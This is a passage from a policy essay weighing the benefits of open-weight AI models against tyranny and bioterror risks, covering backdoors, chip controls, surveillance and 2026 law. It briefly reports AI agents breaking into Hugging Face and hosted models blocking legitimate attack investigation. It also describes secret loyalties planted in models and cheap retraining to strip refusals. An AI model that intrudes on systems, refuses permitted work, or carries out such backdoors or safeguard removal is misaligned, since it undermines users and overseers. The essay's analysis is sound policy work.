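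Four teams are a small sample, and the successful ones had the training data, which most open releases leave out. The need for that data is one reason to want fully open-source models, as Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* urges. An intelligence service with years to prepare might also hide a loyalty in a model much better than researchers testing their colleagues.

The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which several Chinese open models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. The tests don't establish that anyone intended this, but they show that publishing a model doesn't guarantee that it treats everyone alike, and that people may rely on it for some time before a tester notices.

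The main weakness of inspecting public models is that a plotter would keep the relevant one private. Researchers could examine every public model and still miss a secret loyalty in the one that flies the army's drones. Even if the army had started from a published model that researchers had checked, an officer could have added the loyalty afterwards. Somebody has to inspect the systems that the army actually uses. A parliament or a court could appoint inspectors under a duty of secrecy, without making any weights public.

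### Whether rivals could match a would-be ruler

If the danger is exclusive access to AI, the obvious remedy is to make sure others have systems nearly as good. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. Publishing the weights goes further, because it also gives access to rivals that nobody thought to include.

Wide access can prevent tyranny only if open models stay close behind the best closed ones. Alexander says the gap has been about six months for several years. He finds this reassuring because the leading companies would have six months to warn everyone about a dangerous capability before it became public. But if a leading company, or the government that controls it, is itself the danger, it could use those six months to seize power while others still had weaker models.

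How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's ability can be measured by one number, and that this number doubles every six months for the best model. An open model six months behind is then half as able, and its users can probably still resist someone who controls the best one. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lag would leave them with one sixty-fourth of the best model's ability. Open models would therefore give the least protection in the situation that makes exclusive access so alarming. Plotters could also keep their best model unpublished, which would make the real lag longer than the measured one.

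A government's opponents would need computers as well as an equally good model. If the government can run a million copies of the same model and its opponents can run a thousand, it has a thousand times as many artificial analysts and hackers. It may also be able to reduce the number its opponents can run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building controls into AI chips as a safety measure, and warns that a government could use them for "politically motivated denial of computing access".

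Konwinski accepts that open weights alone are not enough. He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would give independent scientists enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits that it would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas those laboratories had missed. The commons might well produce good science, but it is flawed as a defence against a hostile government because it would depend partly on public money and on data centres that the police could find.

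Secrets also get out when people change jobs. The ACLU notes that engineers in Silicon Valley do this often and take ideas with them, partly because California law restricts noncompete agreements. A company there would struggle to stay far ahead for long, even if nobody published any weights, but a military project could do much more to keep its staff from leaving.

Amodei most fears such a project in an authoritarian state, and publishing other models does nothing to prevent it. He prefers chip controls because, he argues in his statement for Anthropic, China makes too few advanced chips of its own to build stronger models than America's. Defenders of open weights can fairly answer that they never promised to stop every tyranny, but this means that open weights can't replace other protections against a secret project.

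Wide release may also help dangerous rivals catch up. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* favours openness by default, but it presents a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people as a greater concern than terrorists. A government like that may be unable to train a frontier model, but it has the laboratories, soldiers and time to make use of a released one.

Defenders have a better reply to the complaint about computers and guns, which is that people resisting a coup need some minimum capability but don't have to match the plotters. A loyal officer who spots a suspicious order, or a newspaper that exposes a plot early, may need only a decent model and a way to reach the public. Some of the organisations that might join the resistance have their own soldiers, courts or broadcasters. Open models could not supply soldiers, but they could help these organisations work together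 when the usual services are down.

How much open models help also depends on how quickly the takeover happens. If a president spent five years packing the courts and closing newspapers, his opponents would get several generations of new open models and have time to learn to use them. But a group with a secret model and an automated army might take over in a weekend, and its opponents would then have only the models already on their computers.

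## Whether entrenched tyranny or a mass-casualty attack is worse

Open models might make a takeover somewhat harder, but they might also help somebody kill a great many people. Whether the first effect outweighs the second depends partly on how bad each disaster would be. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* measures a risk by its probability, its scope (how many people it threatens) and its intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Comparing tyranny with an attack also requires considering duration and the chance of recovery. An epidemic does most of its killing within a few years, while oppression lasts as long as the regime. A country can get rid of a dictator, but nobody would be left to recover from an attack that killed everyone.

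### The break-even rule

On this comparison, publishing a model is worth the risk if

fall in the chance of tyranny × loss from tyranny > rise in the chance of an attack × loss from the attack

The severity of each outcome matters only as far as publishing models changes that outcome's probability. If a coup would succeed with or without open models, its horrors are no reason to publish them. If open models helped rulers more than their opponents, publishing them would make tyranny more likely, so under the rule they should not be published, however terrible tyranny was.

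The simplest common unit for comparing the two losses is the life-year, meaning one year of ordinary, reasonably free life for one person. An attack that kills 100 million people who would each have lived another 40 years destroys 4 billion life-years. (The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, with estimates running from under 20 million to 100 million.) A worldwide tyranny that halves the value of life for 8 billion people over 50 years destroys the equivalent of 200 billion life-years, or 50 times as much. If a release raised the chance of the attack by one percentage point, it would have to lower the chance of this tyranny by more than 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile.

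The ratio of 50 comes entirely from the assumptions, and other assumptions give very different answers:

| Tyranny | Loss in life-years | Ratio to an attack that kills 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people, 50 years, half of life's value | 200 billion | 50 |
| 8 billion people, 5 years, a tenth of life's value | 4 billion | 1 |
| 340 million people, 50 years, half of life's value | 8.5 billion | about 2 |
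| 8 billion people, 1,000 years, half of life's value | 4 trillion | 1,000 |

The third row, for a country about the size of the United States, is probably the best guide to the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe, since a president who seized power in one country would not rule the world.

Nobody has measured how much of life's value a tyranny takes away. Researchers could ask people how many years of free life they would accept in exchange for ten years under a tyranny, and anyone who answered five would be valuing life under tyranny at half the value of free life. An obedient official and a prisoner in a labour camp would surely give different answers. Most people under dictatorships go on working and raising children, which suggests that their lives keep much of their value, although some have risked death to escape.

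In the second row, each person under the tyranny loses the equivalent of six months, and the rule treats 8 billion such losses as equal to 100 million deaths. Many people would reject this because they don't think small losses spread over a large population can add up to something as bad as mass killing. They would always consider a short and mild tyranny the lesser evil.

### If the attack could cause extinction

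If an attack killed everyone, the people now alive would lose 320 billion life-years, compared with 200 billion under the 50-year tyranny. The ratio of the tyranny's losses to the attack's would therefore fall from 50 to about 0.6. To avoid a net loss, release would then have to lower the chance of tyranny by at least 1.6 times as much as it raised the chance of extinction.

The figures change again if future generations count. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, with 8 billion people alive at any time. Extinction would then mean a loss of 80 trillion life-years, 400 times the loss from the 50-year tyranny. But the loss from a tyranny that lasted all 10,000 years would be 40 trillion, half the loss from extinction. Someone who cares equally about present and future people should therefore worry mainly about whether either disaster would be permanent.

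Even a small chance of extinction can make the attack worse than the tyranny. If the attack that kills 100 million people had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone instead, its expected loss would rise from 4 billion life-years to about 800 billion, four times the loss from the 50-year tyranny.

Forecasters disagree widely about this chance. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median probability of 0.8 per cent to a catastrophe from engineered pathogens and 0.01 per cent to extinction. Specialists in biological risk gave 3 per cent and 1 per cent. Taken at face value, these medians imply that about one such catastrophe in 80 would end in extinction according to the superforecasters, and about one in three according to the specialists. Dividing one median by another is crude,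 but a better method is unlikely to close such a wide gap.

The answer also depends on whether never being born counts as a loss. Some philosophers hold that it is no loss to anybody, but that being born into oppression is bad for the person born. On their view, extinction destroys 320 billion life-years however long humanity would have lasted, while tyranny keeps harming each new generation. A worldwide tyranny that halved the value of life would therefore become worse than extinction after 80 years.

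If life under a regime were worse than no life at all, every further year of survival would add to the loss. The economist Bryan Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and quotes the torturer's promise in Orwell's *1984* of "a world of fear and treachery and torment". But Caplan also considers a regime that makes its subjects docile with drugs or genetic engineering and so has little need for brutality. These subjects might say they were happy. They might have lost a tenth of life's value or nearly all of it, depending on whether freedom matters apart from how people feel.

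### Why a tyranny might last

Caplan's remarks come from *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the 20th century were short-lived by nature or by accident, and mostly thinks it was by accident. Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Caplan sees every reason to think that if Hitler had listened to his generals, who wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, he would have ruled until he died, as Stalin and Mao did.

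Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China began to weaken when the tyrant died. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping abandoned most of Mao's economic policies. Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, not because the system had become unworkable, as is usually claimed. The regimes were most secure when millions of people were starving, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners for leader in 1985, but it chose Gorbachev.

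Leaders lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from others and falls behind them, perhaps so far that they can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without a rival to overtake it, and its officials would have no better country to compare it with. A world divided among a few totalitarian states would be nearly as stable.

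Caplan thinks better surveillance would do little to make totalitarian rule last longer, because the police could already control the public, and the people who ended these regimes were hidden sceptics near the top of the party. He worries more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose disloyal officials, genetic selection for obedience, or drugs that keep the dictator alive. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, however, includes surveillance among the technologies that could help a small group entrench its rule, along with tools for persuasion and control. The two views are compatible if regimes use AI to monitor officials as closely as they monitor everyone else.

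AI might also solve the problem of succession more directly. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced AI could keep an institution faithful to a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. A dictator's ideas change when people inherit them, but a computer can store an exact copy of the goals, correct errors and keep backups in many places. If AI systems also did the work of soldiers and officials, the regime would never have to trust a new generation of people.

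They argued that this would be technically possible, not that it was likely. It would require AI systems far more capable and reliable than those of 2026, and a ruler who could align them exactly with his own goals. He would also have to defeat or absorb every rival strong enough to interfere.

In a footnote, Caplan reports Bostrom's suggestion that a country might use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest of the world. He replies that modern communications make it very unlikely that the first country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Defenders of open weights could cite this argument, since publishing models is one way to spread breakthroughs, but open weights may add little protection if Caplan is right that breakthroughs spread anyway.

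### Why a tyranny might fall

Totalitarian regimes have a poor record of survival. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, Mao ruled China for 27, and the Soviet Union collapsed 74 years after the revolution. North Korea's regime has survived for 78 years so far. Three of these four regimes ended, over a combined 191 years of rule, which is a rate of about 1.6 per cent a year. If that rate held, a new regime would last 64 years on average and would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting 1,000 years. It would have even odds of lasting that long only if its chance of falling were below 0.07 per cent a year.

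Four cases is a very small sample, and the count depends on what qualifies as an ending. China, for example, stopped being totalitarian after Mao, but the Communist Party still governs it. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been much more durable than totalitarian ones, because they provide reasonable prosperity and can safely let their people see the outside world. A long-lived tyranny may therefore take away less of life's value each year, which makes the table's fourth row, a thousand years at half value, look less likely.

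*Stable totalitarianism*, an article from 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past regimes to war, resistance and failed succession plans. It ranks permanent totalitarianism below the organization's most pressing problems because it would require several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself.

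A ruler would struggle to eliminate rivalry inside his regime, even with AI. If he replaces his generals with machines, he still depends on the people who train and maintain them, who can also plot. If he can give a model a secret loyalty, so can his head of security. Even AI systems that copied his goals exactly wouldn't settle every dispute about what he would have wanted, and his heirs might fight over who gets to interpret those goals. These are good reasons to expect an AI-backed regime to fall eventually, but they weaken as the systems take over their own training and maintenance.

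Even a small chance that a tyranny becomes permanent can account for most of its expected loss. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that a tyranny lasts 50 years and a 5 per cent chance that AI lets it last 10,000. Its expected duration is about 550 years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. People who agree that an AI-backed tyranny would probably collapse within a lifetime can therefore still disagree tenfold about its expected loss, because they give different odds to the unlikely case.

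### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of them expected no model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

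So the estimate should have risen to 1.5 per cent, but a later panel's median was again 0.3 per cent. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their question was slightly broader, as it also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The result suggests that forecasts of what the risk will be if AI gains a given capability are shaky, though it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the panels were made up of different people.

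The panel had also expected the Massachusetts laboratory trial to show a large benefit from AI. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with models would finish the core tasks, but only about 5 per cent did. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the 2028 risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The middle half of the answers to the first survey spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The question also covered laboratory accidents, so these figures overstate the chance of a deliberate attack.

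The Forecasting Research Institute asked its specialists to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent a year. It fell to 0.4 per cent if governments required companies to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against attempts to get round their safeguards, and required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The survey combined these measures, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from keeping the weights private, and screening might account for most of it.

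*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead used historical cases, expert judgement and base rates from similar events to build a simple model of a terrorist working alone. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Another version of the report gives a rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent and 12,000 additional deaths. The two versions imply an average of roughly 1.4 to 2 million deaths per epidemic, far below the 100 million in the illustrative attack. The report calls its forecasts highly uncertain and says that scenarios in which AI also helps discover viruses do more damage.

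### Estimates of the chance of tyranny

The available figures for tyranny are much worse. Caplan openly guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one.

Caplan's numbers don't fit the rest of his chapter. He puts the chance of such a tyranny at 5 per cent overall and 25 per cent if there is a single world state, which implies that the chance of a single world state is at most 20 per cent. But he also writes that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If he thinks it has at least an even chance, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5 per cent.

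The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a forecast of a 5 per cent chance that at least five of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Respondents who expected higher numbers argued that rapid progress in AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. But a country can become authoritarian without AI, and its government may lose power ten years later. Davidson's personal estimate is a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, but a coup need not produce a lasting tyranny. Neither figure is a sound estimate of the chance of entrenched tyranny through AI, or shows how much open weights would change that chance.

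Suppose that publishing open weights accounts for the whole difference between a 1.25 and a 0.4 per cent annual risk of an epidemic, which is the most it could account for in that scenario, and that the average epidemic kills 2 million people. The expected loss is then 680,000 life-years a year. If the annual risk of a coup is about 0.35 per cent, as Davidson's estimate implies, and every coup leads to a 50-year tyranny over 340 million people, open weights would have to prevent a little over 2 per cent of coups to offset that loss.

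That sounds achievable, but it leaves out the largest attacks. If open weights also added a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people, they would have to prevent about 16 per cent of the coups. No survey can reliably distinguish a yearly chance of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000. It is also far from clear that open models would stop one coup in six, since they give the least protection against a fast takeover with a secret model. A chance of extinction would raise the requirement much further for anyone who counts future generations, while a chance of permanent tyranny would lower it.

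### When one disaster leads to the other

The calculation so far treats the two disasters as separate, but an attack can lead to harsh surveillance, as it does in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story. If one attack in ten led to the 50-year worldwide tyranny, the average loss from the illustrative attack would rise from 4 billion life-years to 24 billion. To offset the harm, a release that raised the chance of such an attack by one percentage point would then have to lower the chance of tyranny by 0.12 points through its other effects, instead of 0.02.

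One in ten may be too high. The United States greatly expanded its surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, but it continued to change governments through elections. Most democracies also lifted their Covid restrictions. Neither case involved an unknown attacker who had killed anything like 100 million people and might strike again, so they are only weak evidence of how a frightened public would behave after such an attack.

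Tyrannies also kill on a mass scale. Caplan puts the civilian deaths caused by the totalitarian governments of the 20th century at over 100 million. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that all governments killed about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He collected published low and high figures for each regime and chose values in between, so errors in those figures carry over into his total. Such totals also depend on which famine deaths one counts as killings. Even so, the totalitarian governments killed at least as many people as the illustrative attack would, before counting any harm to the survivors.

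This affects the comparison most when the tyranny is short. An even chance of killing 100 million people adds 2 billion life-years to the expected loss, which raises it by only 1 per cent for the 50-year tyranny but by 50 per cent for the 5-year one. Caplan adds that most of the brutality was not needed to stay in power, because it was meant to change how people lived. A future ruler who only wanted to stay in power might kill far fewer people.

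Totalitarian rule can make other disasters worse too. People who are afraid to bring bad news will hide an outbreak or a laboratory accident, and a leader nobody dares to correct can make a catastrophic mistake. Caplan grants that such regimes are in some ways better equipped to handle a danger once they take it seriously. A thorough police state would probably catch some lone attackers, but it would exempt its own weapons laboratories from the surveillance.

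Fear of an attack might also lead to tyranny even if no attack happens. On the blog Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. Bostrom had suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect better against totalitarianism than separate countries do. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably begin as a democracy, but argued that if it later became totalitarian, no free country would remain to show its subjects and officials that people could live differently.

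## How central control of AI would work and how it could be abused

Central control of AI is more likely to start with ordinary measures, such as export licences and safety tests, than with the world government Caplan warned about. Few people openly ask for more than these measures. In August 2026 Astral Codex Ten noted that nobody admitted to leading a campaign against open weights, and that most AI safety organisations were neutral. A few had proposed policies that would end open weights, but they described this as collateral damage. How intrusive control becomes depends on where a government applies it, which could be anywhere from chip exports to individual users.

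### Chips and training runs

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to American Action Forum, a policy institute, the United States has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep chipmaking equipment from China, and has extended its controls to chips that customers rent remotely. To enforce these controls, officials have to know who buys the chips, where they end up and who rents time on them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places.

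Chatham House grants that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but the controls didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. DeepSeek did so partly by using memory more efficiently. Some restricted chips also reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply them. In July a White House official accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but they can't stop people from running a published one on chips they already have.

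Large training runs are also hard to hide. A regulator could require developers and data-centre owners to report any run above a set number of arithmetic operations, and could then test the finished model before release. China's draft export rules use 10^26 operations as one of their thresholds. A run of that size would occupy about 29,000 AI chips for 100 days if each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second in practice.

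Retraining a published model to stop refusing requests takes very little computing by comparison. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). If a model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and an attacker trains it on ten million tokens, he needs about 2 × 10^18 operations, or 80 minutes of one chip's time. A threshold low enough to catch him would also catch a vast amount of ordinary computing. A government that trains a model in secret will not report the run.

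### Distillation

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. The companies that sell access are best placed to stop this. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect such copying, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill described in the same article, would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctions against them.

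To detect distillation, a company has to look at who its customers are and what they ask. Copiers use proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, so the company can't limit its checks to customers who say they are Chinese. It may catch someone who sends millions of similar questions from a few accounts, but a patient copier can spread the questions over thousands of accounts. Nobody can prevent distillation from an open model, since its users generate the answers on their own machines.

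Just Security points out that a foreign adversary may not need to copy a model, because the answers from a public service could be enough. If a government applied export law to those answers, companies would have to check what users asked and where they were. This would subject ordinary customers to a kind of control first used on hardware shipments.

### Publishing and hosting the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints. It begins with the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic was a very effective chokepoint because the government had to deal with only one company. But according to Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai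 released GLM-5.2 the next day for any business to download and run on its own hardware. The US government could not have shut that model down with a similar order.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The easy part would be to forbid American developers to publish them, because there are few such developers and the government knows who they are. The government could then order Hugging Face to remove the files and cloud companies to stop offering the models. These companies have offices and bank accounts, so they would probably obey.

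After that a ban gets much harder to enforce. A foreign developer can publish from a country that doesn't take part, and people can share files directly. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded more than a billion times and are the basis of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, a model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. These cases are common. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

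Police would also have trouble recognising a banned model. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it checks model files for alterations using cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. Police could use hashes to find exact copies of a banned model on a seized computer. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so they would miss a copy that had been even slightly retrained.

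A ban would still keep new models out of the most convenient places to get them, and some would-be attackers would give up or settle for a worse model. It would work best if it covered every developer able to build a dangerous model and took effect before any of them published one. If it came later, it would mostly stop people who obey the law.

### Monitoring users

A closed model's developer can stop misuse only if it can tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Atlantic Council says, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to investigate the attack, but the hosted models blocked the work. The company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems instead.

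Nobody outside can watch a model that runs on a private machine. Two committees of the House of Representatives spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and warned in their November report that billing records from services such as OpenRouter could "drastically understate" that use. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) explains that those records leave out anyone who runs a model privately. For their case studies of three companies, the committees relied on documents, written answers and briefings, which a poisoner would not provide.

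Publishing a model's weights gives a government many more people to watch. While the weights are private, it can supervise a few dozen developers at most, and they can monitor their own customers. Once the weights are public, it has to supervise every company that hosts models, then the sites and networks that carry the files, and finally every computer able to run one. Those include gaming computers in a great many private homes, which can run models about a year behind the frontier.

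The authorities could search those computers, or require chips and operating systems to report what they run. In Bostrom's Panopticon they would not need to break encryption, because they could see everything people typed or had on their screens. Monitoring orders for synthetic DNA instead of the model would be less intrusive.

### The law in late 2026

No major government has gone nearly that far. On August 4, 2026, the White House told American AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested under its new safety framework, according to The Straits Times. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says American open-weight models are exempt too. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House had not published the framework. Xinhua reports that the framework asks developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking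 abilities before release. Submission is voluntary, though some people in the industry thought refusing was risky.

The framework thus covers models that their developers could still withdraw, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. One practical reason is that an American programme has little power over a developer in Beijing. The omission was still a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both kinds. Xinhua's sources say that open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their capabilities jump. To prevent harm, reviewers would have to detect the jump before the developer published the weights.

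The House committees' November report made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says they include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. But the committees also want more American open models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they propose a national initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

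The report mainly argues against depending on China, and acting on it would do little to stop a poisoner from downloading a model. Uren calls its account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", because it warns of problems that ordinary tests might miss, and any AI system could have such problems. He is more worried that American laboratories will lose to cheaper competitors.

Several other proposals are before Congress, mostly about chips and copying. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes one that would restrict remote access to advanced chips and another that would let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems themselves. In November, the department issued its own rule against remote access by Chinese companies. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that members of both parties were pushing for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill. Any proposal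 Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then decide what to revive.

An American licensing law for weights would also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wanted to stop a film had to act quickly, go to court and carry the burden of proof. A similar rule for AI would let a developer challenge a license refusal without having to prove that its model was harmless.

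The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of the duties that apply to developers of closed ones, according to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley. The exemption mainly covers technical documentation, and it doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in both the Act and its accompanying code of practice.

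China may do more than anyone else to limit open weights. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists thresholds that include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, which the supplier controls. If the final rules cover publishing weights, the Chinese government could stop the release of the strongest open models without searching computers abroad. Foreign users would then depend on services that the government could order companies to switch off.

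Özcan and colleagues compared the AI rules in Europe, the United States, China and Britain and found no shared standard for deciding when or how a developer should publish an advanced model.

### Eight million false alarms

Even with very accurate technology, a government that monitored everyone would miss some plotters and flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose that one person in a million is plotting mass murder, which is about Bostrom's guess for the apocalyptic residual. A world of 8 billion people would then have 8,000 plotters. A system that detects 99 per cent of them finds 7,920 and misses 80. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else, it raises about 8 million false alarms, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter it finds.

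Bostrom suggests that in the "easy nukes" world, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. He is predicting how frightened people would behave, not recommending the policy. The system in the example would jail ten times as many innocent people per plotter. To reach 100 to 1, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.01 per cent, and the government would still jail nearly 800,000 innocent people.

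The ratio gets worse if plotters are rarer. If one person in 100 million were a plotter, the same system would find 79 of the 80 plotters and raise about 100,000 false alarms for each one it found. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system assesses people. If it reassessed everyone each day, with the same error rate and independent errors, it would raise 8 million false alarms a day, and almost a third of innocent people would set off at least one within a year.

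Supporters of surveillance can fairly reply that an alarm doesn't have to lead to prison. In Bostrom's Panopticon, an officer looks at the video first and may simply ask for an explanation. Suppose this second check confirms 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent people. Of those judged once, about 7,840 plotters and 80,000 innocent people would still be flagged, or about 10 innocent people for every plotter. But the second check removes this many false alarms only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A virologist working late, or a novelist researching a book about a plague, might look suspicious to both.

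The second check also lets more plotters through, about 160 instead of 80. If one person can start a pandemic that kills billions, either number is far too high. The government could catch more plotters by treating weaker evidence as suspicious, but it would then flag more innocent people.

### Capture, mission creep and the loss of dissent

A system that can find plotters can also find a government's opponents. Bostrom concedes that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. People might become guarded and conventional if they thought everything they said was recorded. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

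Tabarrok goes further. He judges a global surveillance state only by its effect on the risk of catastrophe, and argues that it might increase that risk. To protect humanity indefinitely, the state would have to stay in power, so it would crush dissent, perhaps by killing on a huge scale. It would also hold back inventions that might strengthen its rivals, including antidotes to dangerous technologies, while developing weapons for itself. If a religious group or a small clique captured the state, the new rulers could benefit even if huge numbers of people died under them.

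He is persuasive about capture, because Bostrom offers no mechanism that would keep such a state devoted to preventing catastrophes. But most of his argument depends on a permanent world government with its own police and weapons. It is much weaker against an office that tests a few models before release and can't arrest anyone.

Governments can expand even limited powers over AI. According to the National Law Review, the June order against Anthropic came in an unpublished letter, which reportedly relied on controls meant for military-intelligence uses. Nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the American government publishes its rules. Access to Fable returned on July 1, while Mythos remained restricted to approved American institutions. Officials may have been right to worry about hacking, but the public had no published rule to judge them by. A later government could use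 the same kind of unpublished order for a worse reason.

Restrictions on open models can also silence people without arrests. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models help prevent a government from interfering with access to information. If the only legal AI services were monitored, a dissident might decide not to ask an AI about organising a protest.

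Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail and would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to them. He thought this could reverse the gains of the Enlightenment, when knowledge and power spread beyond a small elite. He also argued that governments should regulate how people use general-purpose models, because nobody can guarantee that such a model is safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer is.

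His point about power gets stronger as models improve, because exclusive access becomes more valuable. But his remedy, a law against harmful uses, gets weaker. It can punish a company that discriminates or a man who commits fraud, but it can't deter someone who is willing to die, and the police may not see what he is doing on his own computer until people fall ill.

### Pressure on a company that refuses

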